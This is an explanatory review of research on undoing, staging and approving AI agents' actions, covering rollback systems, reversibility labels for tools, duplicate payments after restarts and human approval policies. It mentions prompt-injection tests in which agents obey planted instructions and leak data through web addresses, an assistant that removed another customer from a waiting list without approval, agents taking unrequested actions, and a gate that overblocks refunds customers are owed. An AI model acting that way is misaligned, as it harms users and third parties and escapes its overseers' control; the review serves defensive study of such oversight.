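Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent mainly so that several agents can work on one system at the same time. CoAgent puts the agents in order at the start and aims for the result they would have produced by working one at a time in that order. If an agent makes a change that conflicts with changes already made by agents later in the order, CoAgent reverses those changes, makes the new one and then redoes them. CoAgent can't reverse emails or payments, so it holds them until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

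CoAgent also notifies an agent when something it has read changes. In one test, an agent repaired three services running a faulty software version while a second agent made a trial copy of one of them. The second agent copied the faulty version just before the repair. When CoAgent notified it of the change, it corrected the version in its copy and kept the rest of its work.

The main test used ten pairs of conflicting tasks, half of them simulated office work and half repairs on a small but real cluster of cloud software. Each method had ten attempts at each pair. Without coordination, the agents passed 13% of the trials. With CoAgent, they did about 5% worse than agents that took turns, but finished 1.4 times as fast. Compared with taking turns, making agents lock whatever they were using saved almost no time, and restarting an agent after every conflict was slower. Most of CoAgent's failures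 came from agents that received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered.

In a second test, CoAgent solved 63 of 71 cloud-repair tasks, against 45 for an agent using the same model with an unrestricted command line. This is weak evidence for undo, because Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to CoAgent's list of tools, which pointed the agent towards likely faults. All 12 tools that changed the system had a working reverse script, but neither test measured how often such scripts fully restored the system after a mistake.

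Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor save checkpoints so that users can go back when the work goes wrong. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checkpoint covers the agent's local state but can't undo what the agent did to an outside service. If the orders database ran at a cloud provider, a rewind would take the agent back to the moment before DROP DATABASE, but the database would still be gone, and the agent's conversation would no longer show who had deleted it. Cursor users have also reported that a local rewind of one agent's work reverted the work of others.

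An interface can at least warn people about this. Yang and colleagues built one that marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows which steps it would restore and flags effects that it can't compensate for automatically. In a 37-person study, participants felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more than they did with a chat interface. But both interfaces replayed the same outcomes, so the study measured people's confidence, not whether they recovered more.

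### Planning a compensating step

SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga method to agents by pairing each step with another that compensates for it. It also records which steps depend on which, so if a flight booking fails, it can cancel only the hotel and train bookings that depended on the flight.

For DROP DATABASE, the compensating step might be to restore last night's backup. The shop would then lose today's orders, and if it had no backup, there would be nothing to restore. SagaLLM can save snapshots of the data a task uses, but the designer would have to make sure a snapshot included the whole database.

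Chang and Geng illustrate SagaLLM with a trip to Berlin and Cologne, but they tested it on four planning puzzles and made no real bookings. In one puzzle, a family has to gather for Thanksgiving dinner at 6 p.m. while somebody always watches the oven. When the father's flight landed three hours late, Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new plan that left the oven unattended and moved dinner to 6.30. SagaLLM stores such constraints outside the main conversation and has small checking agents compare each new plan with them.

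The test supports keeping a separate record of constraints, but SagaLLM had to undo only a schedule. OpenAI's o1 also met all the family's constraints without SagaLLM, but then added half an hour for traffic that nobody had mentioned. Both models date from early 2025 or earlier, so a current model might need less help.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. According to Kang and colleagues, STRATUS treats each attempted repair as a transaction and lists its actions. It measures the fault's severity to decide whether to keep the repair, and a separate undo agent can reverse the listed actions.

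If a repair deleted the orders database, the website would fail, so STRATUS would probably detect the failure and start the undo, but it would need a copy of the data to restore it. If the repair instead deleted an archive that no program was using, the severity might not rise, and STRATUS might leave the deletion in place.

Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two collections of cloud-repair problems. Its ability to undo bad repairs probably helped, but the figure counts repaired faults, not successful undos. Evidence from real companies is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a 2026 review, found that the evidence for reliability practices in agent applications, including rollback, comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with only one study of such applications in real use.

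### Looking for a way back before acting

Before an agent changes something, POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues, looks for tools that could reverse the change and blocks the call if it finds no adequate way to reverse it. POLAR doesn't undo anything itself. A person has to describe each tool in advance in a fixed format, which gives the tool a score between 0 and 1.

| What the description says | Score |
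|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action exactly | The author's confidence in the description |
| The action can be reversed under a stated condition | The same confidence if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for the action at some loss | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action sends something to an outsider | 0 |

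If undoing the work would take several steps, the lowest score counts. POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

Suppose the shop has a tool that restores last night's backup. Whoever writes the descriptions gives it a confidence of 0.95 and rates the loss of a day's orders at 0.2. DROP DATABASE then scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and POLAR blocks it. If the shop made hourly backups and the same person rated the loss at 0.05, the score would be about 0.90 and POLAR would allow the command. POLAR wouldn't test whether the backup worked, so a corrupted backup would get the same score as a good one.

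Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with a language model playing the customers. They ran six models in each setting, with 150 attempts per combination, and compared each model's average score with and without POLAR. The score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. The small model Qwen3-8B rose from 0.35 to 0.46 out of 1 at the airline, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 at the shop. At the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers are often entitled to request.

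Even the gains may have had little to do with POLAR's search for ways to undo changes. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks, POLAR accepted only exact inverses. The airline's tools had none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full search. A weak agent often makes the wrong change, so it may do better by making fewer changes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown POLAR to be better than a simple rule that refuses most changes. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

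### When the user changes the task halfway

An agent may also have to undo work that was correct at the time because the user now wants something else. Zhai and colleagues measure how well the agent's tools allow for this with a reversibility ratio. For a task *T* it is

ρ(*T*) = (tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible) / (all tools available for the task).

Suppose an agent that organises a dinner has eight tools. Three look things up, three edit private drafts, one books a venue that charges a cancellation fee, and one makes payments. The ratio is 6/8, or 0.75.

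An operator can calculate the ratio, ρ, before the agent starts, but it is based on the number of tools, not how often the agent uses each one. Zhai and colleagues infer that in a run of *n* actions, at least (1 − ρ)*n* will be costly or impossible to undo on average. That holds only if the agent uses the risky tools at least in proportion to their number. If an agent searches for venues 50 times and pays once, a much smaller share of its actions is risky than the ratio suggests.

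They also propose a rule for how far back to go when the user changes the request:

1. Go through the agent's past actions from the beginning and find the first one that conflicts with the new request and that the agent can't exactly reverse.
2. Undo or compensate for that action and everything after it, as far as possible.
3. Keep all the earlier work and plan the rest again from there.

An agent that goes back less far than this rule requires leaves the conflicting action in place, and one that goes back further throws away good work and may have to pay for more cancellations. The rule therefore gives the best single point to return to, but returning to a single point may not be the best strategy. If an agent books an indoor hall and then orders flowers, and the user decides to hold the dinner outdoors, an agent following the rule cancels the flowers as well as the hall. An agent that repaired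 only the affected steps, as CoAgent's agents do, could keep the flowers.

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule by having the model DeepSeek-V3 plan an event, arrange a trip and publish a report, each of which took 12 to 15 steps. Right after the agent first did something it couldn't exactly reverse, such as sending a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user made a request that contradicted that action. The researchers split 1,008 runs equally among seven methods, and another DeepSeek model rated the results from 1 to 5. The table shows the five main methods.

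| How the agent handled the change | Quality | Wasted steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| It knew about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| It undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| It returned to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| It carried on with the new request but undid nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| It ignored the change | 1.99 | 0 |

A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the rule, and the small difference in quality could easily be due to chance. But the timing favoured the rule, because the change always came when there was only about one step to undo. In a further simulation with a scripted stand-in for the model, the change came after all the hard-to-undo actions. The rule then wasted 2.1 steps and a restart wasted 7.7, less than four times as many. The rule also didn't save computing, since in the main experiment it used about 17% more tokens (the units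 of text a model processes) than a restart.

The rule worked less well with a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, where it scored 2.07, compared with 2.48 for a full restart and 2.08 for ignoring the change. Going back to the right place helps only if the agent can then make a good new plan.

Zhai and colleagues also simulated all the tools and labelled each one's reversibility in advance. A real hotel might not answer the cancellation request, and a real agent might not know that a tool was irreversible until it had used it.

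### How software learns that a tool is dangerous

All these systems need someone to say what each tool does and how to reverse it. POLAR relies on a person for this. CoAgent uses a separate agent that may inspect the system but not change it, and that writes each new tool together with its reverse script. Many tools also come with descriptions from their developers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, lets a developer attach hints such as these:

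- **Read-only:** the tool doesn't change anything.
- **Destructive:** the tool may delete or overwrite things, and not just add to them.
- **Open-world:** the tool deals with outside people or systems, such as the web.

If the developer leaves out one of these hints, the standard's default is the riskier answer. But the standard can't ensure that hints are true, so a careless developer could label a deletion tool as read-only. The standard includes a warning against relying on hints from a source that the operator doesn't trust.

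Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own registry of tools, which they drafted and audited with AI help. Based on the hints, they rated read-only tools R0 (no effect). They rated the remaining tools R4 (irreversible) if they were open-world, R3 (hard to recover) if they were destructive but confined to a closed system, and R1 (restorable) otherwise.

The hints implied a different class from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared, or about a quarter. They were stricter than the registry for 85 tools and more lenient for 33. No combination of hints means "compensable", so the hints inevitably disagreed with the registry on all 13 tools it puts in that class.

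Ten tools are more worrying because they are labelled irreversible in the registry but read-only in the hints. An operator who relied on the hints would let an agent use them freely. Overall, that operator would skip human approval for 20 tools that require it under the registry, and require approval for 41 that don't. The registry's labels are only drafts, so the registry may be wrong in some of these cases.

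A hint also applies to a whole tool, however the agent uses it. A tool that runs database commands has the same hints for a harmless lookup and for DROP DATABASE. Waghmare and Sufi's rules can also examine the command itself, but this is tricky because a command that begins with SELECT, which normally just reads data, can call a function that changes something.

Sometimes even the exact call isn't enough to tell whether an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a simple web form that didn't save drafts, closed the tab and reopened it. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When they used a rich-text editor without saving, they lost the text in all three browsers. A reversibility label for "close tab" would therefore have to depend on the browser and the page.

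### Why an agent may pay twice after a restart

When an agent crashes, the software that runs it may return it to its last checkpoint and let it try again. This is risky if the agent did something between the checkpoint and the crash. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent sends Bob $500 and then crashes. The software restores it to a point before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment and sends him another $500.

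Banks and payment companies typically prevent duplicate payments by having the payer attach a unique identifier to each payment. If the same identifier arrives twice, the bank doesn't pay again. This works for an ordinary program that resends the same request. But an agent that makes up its own identifier will probably choose a different one after a restart, and the bank then treats the two requests as separate payments. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't reliably fix this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change what it writes.

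Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked for duplicate identifiers. All ten runs that returned to a checkpoint paid twice, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. The test was small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The simplest fix is to have ordinary software create the identifier and store it outside the checkpoint before the first attempt. If the software always uses the same identifier for "January rent to Bob", a restored agent can't pay January's rent twice, but it can still pay February's. The bank also has to keep old identifiers long enough to recognise a repeated payment.

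Zheng and colleagues propose a more flexible method, which they haven't yet built. A program would log every irreversible call, and after a restore a language model would compare each new call with the log. If a new call meant the same thing as a logged one, the program would return the old result without acting again. If it differed, for example because the recipient had changed, the program would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. This could cover tools that don't accept identifiers, but the language model might wrongly treat a second genuine payment as a repeat of the first.

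A restart can also bring back a one-time approval that the agent has already used, so the service that accepts the approval should keep its own list of used ones. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service with such a list rejected every attempt to reuse an approval.

Agents can repeat actions even when the model isn't at fault. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five popular frameworks for building agents, using fixed scripts with no language model in the main tests. CrewAI repeated finished steps when it resumed, although its documentation said it wouldn't. LangGraph kept finished work when it paused for a person's approval, but repeated some of it after a crash. LlamaIndex Workflows also repeated work, but its documentation warned developers to make that work safe to repeat. Moving a payment agent from one framework to another could therefore cause double payments, even if the agent's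 instructions stay the same.

Khan also found that when several processes picked up the same approval at once, the action usually ran once for each process, so three processes could make one approved payment three times. Khan fixed this by making each process claim the approval in a shared record before acting. The first process to claim it went ahead, and the software blocked the others before they acted.

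## What share of consequential actions can be staged or undone?

Undo software matters most if agents often do things that are hard to reverse, and two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how often that happens. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic judged 0.8% of tool calls irreversible, based on a random sample of 998,481 calls from agents that its customers had built on its Claude models. In November, Waghmare and Sufi rated tools rather than calls. They found that 21.5% of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, were irreversible. Among the 203 tools that change anything, the share was 56.7%.

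| Class | Tools | Share of all 536 | Share of the 203 that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | 333 | 62.1% | Not applicable |
| R1: restorable | 31 | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| R2: compensable | 18 | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| R3: hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% | 19.2% |
| R4: irreversible | 115 | 21.5% | 56.7% |

### Why the figures differ

An agent may have a dangerous tool but rarely use it. Suppose a support agent has ten tools, and only the one that sends email does something irreversible. In a day, the agent looks up 495 records and sends five emails. Irreversible actions then account for 10% of its tools but only 1% of its calls.

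Waghmare and Sufi also label each tool by the broadest effect it can have. A tool that can run any database command counts as irreversible even if the agent uses it only to correct spelling. The totals in the table don't reflect the rules that can put a particular call in a lower class.

The 0.8% is a share of all calls, including those that only read something. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of agents, τ-bench and AgentDojo, and found that 22% of tool calls had an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion or a message. If the same share held for Anthropic's sample, about 3.6% of the calls with an outside effect would be irreversible.

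Software engineering accounted for nearly half of Anthropic's calls, and much of that work is editing files that a program such as Git can restore. But even if none of the software calls were irreversible, only about 1.6% of the other calls would be. Both adjustments together give about 7%, still far below 56.7%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the broad labels and from how rarely agents use their riskiest tools. The two studies may also define "irreversible" differently.

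Sampling by call also gives long tasks more weight, as Anthropic points out. Suppose one agent makes 300 edits to a program, and another answers a complaint in four calls, the last of which is an email to the customer. Only one of the 304 calls is irreversible, but half of the tasks include an irreversible step.

### How far to trust the labels

Claude labelled the calls in Anthropic's study because privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying data. The company checked the labels against internal data where it could. It reports that Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involvement, but sometimes labelled a call as having human involvement when there was none. The main text gives no error rate for the "irreversible" label. Its one example is an email to a customer, and the precise definition is in an appendix.

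Labeling errors would matter a great deal because the category is so small. Claude marked roughly 8,000 calls as irreversible. If it had wrongly marked one in 200 of the calls that were not irreversible, about 5,000 of those 8,000 would be mistakes. If it had instead missed half of the irreversible calls, the true rate would be about 1.6%.

Both kinds of error are likely. Claude had each call and its context, but not always information about the system behind it. When an agent deleted a folder, for example, that information may not have shown whether a backup existed. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. Some of the financial trades may never have gone through, and an email sent in a test may have reached nobody. The true share could easily be half or double the published one, but only very large errors would bring it near 20%.

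The labels in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are drafts. Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools and left two unrated because there was too little evidence. Of the other 148, 75 kept their draft rating, 67 were rated harder to undo, and six were rated easier to undo.

This pattern suggests the draft was too lenient, but it doesn't show how accurate it was. Sufi is one of the draft's two authors, and for 139 of the 148 tools he approved in batches ratings that an AI had proposed. Some of those proposals were wrong. For example, the AI proposed that a tool for searching a web page had no effect, overlooking an option that saves the results to a file. In other cases the two ratings rested on different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change or who would carry out the recovery.

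The 150 tools were also not representative of the registry. They included every restorable and compensable tool, but only 34 of the 333 tools with no effect. Sufi raised the rating of 30 of the 31 restorable tools, so nearly half of the raised ratings were in a class that makes up 6% of the registry.

Scaling the review's results for each class up to the full class gives a rough correction, which raises the irreversible share from 21.5% to about 31% of all tools, and from 56.7% to about 65% of tools that change something. These corrected figures are very uncertain because more than half of the increase comes from three reviewed tools that Sufi moved from R0 in the draft to R4. The result for restorable tools is more useful to an operator, because Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy lets agents use those tools without asking. Before following that policy, an operator should test whether each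 tool labelled "restorable" really is.

### Other counts of what agents do

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded test runs to see which calls different approval rules would have stopped. In 1,209 ordinary runs, a rule requiring approval before any call that writes something would have stopped 1,895 of 8,761 calls, or about 22%. That is close to Mohammadi's figure, but the studies used overlapping tests, so they don't independently confirm each other.

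The share varied a lot with the kind of work. It was about 5% in travel planning, where the agent mostly searched, and 30% in banking. Both figures come from small samples, with only 27 calls in banking. All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks the test designers wrote, so the results can't show what agents do in real companies.

For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected a much larger set of 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort them by function. About 36% were "action" tools, which directly change something outside the agent, close to the 38% of tools in the registry that change something. Human experts agreed with Claude's sorting 81% of the time.

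Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. This is consistent with the finding that only 22% of calls change anything, because downloads don't measure how often each tool is called. Stein had to count each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a developer who installs a server and uses only its search tool still adds to the count for its deletion tool.

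Stein leaves reversibility to future work. Measuring it tool by tool may get harder, because general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, made up 14% of the tools but 45% of downloads, and no single reversibility label fits everything an agent can do with them. Narrower tools for risky actions are spreading too. The number of public servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

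The reversibility ratio that Zhai and colleagues calculate for a task can't be used to estimate what share of consequential actions can be staged or undone. In their tests, they set the ratio at 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 by choosing which tools the agent had, so these values don't show what is typical.

### What 0.8% means over a long task

A small share of calls can add up. If each call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that a task of 100 calls includes at least one is

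1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

For a task of ten calls it is about 8%, and for one of 500 calls about 98%.

Most irreversible calls aren't mistakes, though. If one in 50 were wrong, tasks of 100 calls would produce an average of one irreversible mistake in about every 60 tasks. An operator who runs 1,000 such tasks a day would still have to deal with about 16 irreversible mistakes.

The 55% figure is correct only if calls are independent, and real calls aren't. At a rate of 0.8%, a task of 100 calls contains an average of 0.8 irreversible calls. If no task had more than one, 80% of tasks would include an irreversible call. If the irreversible calls were all in tasks that contained no other calls, only 0.8% of tasks would include any. The true chance could be anywhere from 0.8% to 80%, depending on how the irreversible calls are spread across tasks.

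The share of actions that can be staged or undone depends a lot on the kind of task. An agent that tidies up code may make hundreds of calls without doing anything irreversible, while one that answers customers sends a message almost every time. In the test runs Mohammadi analysed, each agent's outside effects were usually few and came near the end of the run. Agents given the same task also tended to produce the same effects, far more often than chance would explain.

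Mistakes can spread between agents in the same way. AgentDojo tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read, such as web pages or emails. Mohammadi compared agents that had different tasks but read the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them produced the same outside effect.

This can happen without an attacker. Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents at one company, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. When a price alert gave them all a reason to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the money the company couldn't recover averaged 2.4 times the $250,000 it was willing to risk. An operator who multiplied one agent's usual risk by 50 would have missed this overrun, because the agents all bought on the same day.

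### How many actions can be staged?

These studies estimate how many actions are irreversible, but not how many could be staged. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have measured that. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) comes closest, because it examines how developers involve people in an agent's work, including through approval gates. But surveying the gates developers chose to add doesn't identify the other actions that could have waited.

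Staging is hard to count because it depends on which tools the agent has. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into 12 classes and rates drafting a regulatory filing as fully reversible but submitting one as irreversible. Two agents could therefore do the same work and get opposite ratings because one saves its filing as a draft and the other submits it. The scheme also rates moving funds as irreversible in general, although a payer has five banking days to reverse certain mistaken ACH payments.

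Software that sits between an agent and its tools can in principle hold any call, as CoAgent does with emails and payments. So it would be more useful to know how many actions can be delayed without making the task fail, and in how many of those a reviewer could spot a mistake. Researchers could measure both by holding a random sample of calls for an hour, recording which tasks failed, and planting some errors to see how many the reviewers caught.

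### Twenty examples

The table compares 20 actions from the earlier examples. An action can be held if someone can inspect it in full before it goes ahead. The next column shows whether the action can be cancelled within a guaranteed period after the order. A "yes" in the last two columns means the operator can restore the earlier state, or compensate for the action, without anyone else's consent. The answers cover only the main effect and assume that someone notices the mistake in time.

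| Action | Hold? | Guaranteed time to cancel? | Restore? | Compensate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file after saving a copy | Yes | No | Yes, if nobody has edited it since | Not needed |
| Delete a file in Google Cloud, with the default settings | Yes | No | Yes, for 7 days | Not needed |
| Cut a server's internet connection to stop a theft | No, the thief would keep copying | No | Yes, by reconnecting it | Not needed |
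| Delete a customer's record in HubSpot | Yes | No | No, its workflows don't come back | Yes, for 90 days |
| Move money between two accounts at one bank | Yes | No | No, both transfers stay on record | Yes, if the money is still there |
| Pay the wrong decorator by ACH | Yes | No | No | Yes, for five banking days, if the account can cover it |
| Pay the wrong decorator by card | Yes | No | No | Only with the merchant's or a bank's help |
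| Pay the wrong decorator by instant transfer | Yes | No | No | Only if the recipient's side agrees |
| Pay the wrong decorator in bitcoin | Yes | No | No | Only if the recipient agrees |
| Book a hotel room with free cancellation | Yes | No | No | Yes, until the hotel's deadline |
| Buy a laptop online in the EU for private use | Yes | No | No | Yes, for 14 days after delivery |
| Buy a ticket for a concert | Yes | No | No | Only with the organiser or another buyer |
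| Accept an offer to settle a lawsuit | Yes | No | No | Only with the other side or a court |
| Email a customer the wrong meeting time | Yes | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail | No | Yes, if the customer reads the correction first |
| Email a salary spreadsheet to an outsider | Yes | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail | No | No |
| Publish a software key by accident | Yes | No | No | Yes, by replacing it before anyone uses it |
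| Delete an AWS encryption key | Yes | 7 to 30 days | No | No |
| Delete a database that has no backup | Yes | No | No | No |
| Obtain a final divorce order for the wrong couple | Yes | No | No | No |
| Inject a drug that has no antidote | Yes | No | No | No |

Someone could hold 19 of the 20 actions for inspection, but only three have a guaranteed cancellation period. The operator could restore the earlier state after three of the 20 and compensate for another seven. Undoing or compensating for five more would require someone else's help, and nobody can undo or compensate for the last five.

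These examples illustrate different mechanisms and aren't a sample of what agents do, so the 50% figure doesn't estimate the share of real actions an operator can undo. Four rows describe the same mistaken payment, sent in different ways. Adding ten more kinds of file edit would raise the share that the operator can restore or compensate for from 50% to 67%. The contrast between holding and cancelling probably depends less on the choice of examples. An operator can put a review step in front of almost any tool, but a guaranteed cancellation period usually has to come from the bank or software company that carries out the order.

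### Counting by value

Counting actions gives each one equal weight. Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions in a month: 960 document edits that would cost $5 each to redo, 30 hotel bookings at $300 each, and 10 instant transfers of $20,000 each. The transfers are only 1% of the actions but about 94% of the value. India's fraud losses were similarly concentrated in the larger transfers.

The full value can overstate the risk, however, because the company may get some of the money back. Mohammadi proposes counting only the loss that would remain after refunds and other recovery, and stopping further actions once the total reaches a set budget. In the simulation, the company recovered an average of 75% of a purchase, so it would expect to lose $5,000 on a mistaken $20,000 order. The system would count $10,400 against the budget, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases. For a mix of refundable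 and nonrefundable purchases, this let agents complete 1.8 times as much business by value as a limit on the full price, without making the company less safe.

Such charges can be badly wrong when many actions fail together. A supplier that would refund one order may not be able to refund 50 at once. Mohammadi tested a case in which the same event triggered the purchases and cut average recovery from 75% to 25%. Losses exceeded the company's limit in 59% of runs, even though the system was within budget according to its own records.

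Disclosures and other non-financial harms are also hard to put a price on. Mohammadi suggests that operators may need separate budgets for money, data and service failures. With a single budget, an operator would have to decide how many leaked salary spreadsheets are as bad as one lost $20,000 transfer.

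## How much autonomy does an undo window justify?

Rough estimates are often enough for an operator to decide when an agent should ask before acting. The operator weighs the small interruption caused by every request against the greater harm caused by an occasional mistake. An undo window reduces that harm if someone notices the mistake in time.

### When it pays to ask first

Suppose a shop's agent clears old files out of Google Cloud storage, where the shop can recover deleted files for seven days. Whether the agent should ask an employee before each deletion depends on six numbers:

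- *p*, the chance that a deletion is a mistake: 1%
- *q*, the chance that someone notices a mistake within the seven days
- *c*, the cost of undoing a mistake: $20 of an employee's time
- *L*, the loss if the file is gone for good: $5,000
- *r*, the share of mistakes that a reviewer catches: 70%
- *h*, the cost of asking

A mistake costs the shop $20 if someone notices in time and $5,000 if nobody does, so the average is *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*. Asking saves that amount only when the deletion is a mistake and the reviewer catches it. It therefore pays to ask when

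*h* < *r* × *p* × (*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*).

If staff notice 90% of mistakes in time, the average mistake costs $518, and asking is worth 0.7 × 0.01 × $518 = $3.63. If they notice 99%, the average falls to $69.80, and asking is worth $0.49. If each check takes one minute of an employee's time at $60 an hour, asking costs $1, so the agent should ask if staff notice 90% of mistakes but not if they notice 99%. The break-even point is about 97.5%.

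The shop can notice more mistakes in time by lengthening the window or by checking sooner. If staff take three days on average to notice a mistake, and the chance of noticing it is the same each day, they notice about 90% within seven days. Doubling the window to 14 days raises that to about 99%, and so does halving the average detection time to a day and a half. Detection time is often easier to change than the window, because a shop can check its records more often but can't extend the five banking days for an ACH reversal.

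### What the rule leaves out

The rule includes the cost of the repair but not the harm done before it. If the agent deletes a price list and someone restores it two days later, the shop has also lost two days of orders. Approval has extra drawbacks too, because correct actions have to wait and reviewers sometimes refuse them.

The rule also uses averages, which can hide a loss that would bankrupt the operator. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $5 million costs $500 on average, but a firm with $100,000 in the bank shouldn't treat it like a $500 expense.

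An operator may also overlook losses that fall on other people. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that someone in Australia used to book gym classes. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and couldn't reverse the change. The user got a place in the class, so counting only the user's losses would have missed the harm to the other customer.

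### "Act alone if reversible, ask if not"

Many operators would prefer a policy that doesn't require six estimates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents always get approval for irreversible actions and generally proceed without it for reversible ones. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy that also covers the cases in between. Under it, an agent must ask before compensable actions unless they fit a budget that someone has approved in advance, and must ask every time before an action that is hard to recover from.

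The simple policy goes wrong when severity or detection time is unusual. A misspelt name in a thank-you email is irreversible, but if it does $5 of harm, asking saves 3.5 cents on average. An archived file may be restorable for seven days after it is deleted, but if staff would notice only 10% of mistaken deletions by then, asking is worth $31.51.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested a gate based on their classes in their replay of recorded test runs. In 949 of the 2,158 runs, the test designers had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of those. Their gate would have held that action for approval in all 29 runs, while a rule requiring approval for any call that writes something would have held it in 18.

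The gate didn't reduce the number of approvals, however. In the ordinary runs, it would have required 1,904, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. A third rule, which required approval only for high-severity actions, needed 1,087 approvals but held only nine of the 29 harmful actions.

All 11 extra catches depended on how the gate treated web reading. Opening a web page usually changes nothing, so the simpler rule allowed it. But an agent can leak a customer's details by including them in the web address, which whoever runs the site can read. So once the agent had read any data, the gate treated every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination was on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web reading as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18 of the 29, the same as the simpler rule.

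The replay therefore supports watching for leaks, but it gives little reason to think that sorting the other actions by reversibility catches more attacks. It shows only when the gate would have sent an action to a reviewer, who might still have approved the harmful action.

### How people supervise agents

The Anthropic study that put irreversible calls at 0.8% also examined how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

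Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user has caught a mistake. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more guidance.

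People were also less involved in complex work. For agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude's labels sometimes overstated human involvement. Complex tasks take more steps, so approving each step is less practical.

Interrupting an agent can keep it from going further but doesn't undo what it has already done. Supervising by interruption therefore suits programming, where people can usually test a change and restore the earlier version. It works less well for an agent that emails customers, because the customer may already have the email by the time someone interrupts.

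### The case for approving each action

Approval happens before the commit, so it can prevent irreversible mistakes. There is also evidence that people catch many unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond its assigned task.

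Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. Each decision took about eight seconds, which would cost 13 cents at $60 an hour. Some of the unrequested actions they approved may have been welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of unrequested actions, close to the 70% in the shop example.

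Participants didn't seem to give special weight to permanence. Twelve of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, the same number that approved $12 of travel insurance. The group was small, and participants may not have cared about the timesheet, but the result suggests a warning about permanence may not be enough to make people refuse.

Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

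### Approval fatigue

Yan's participants faced at most 18 requests, but a coding agent may make hundreds in a day. People who see that many tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The approved requests could all have been harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment.

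A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

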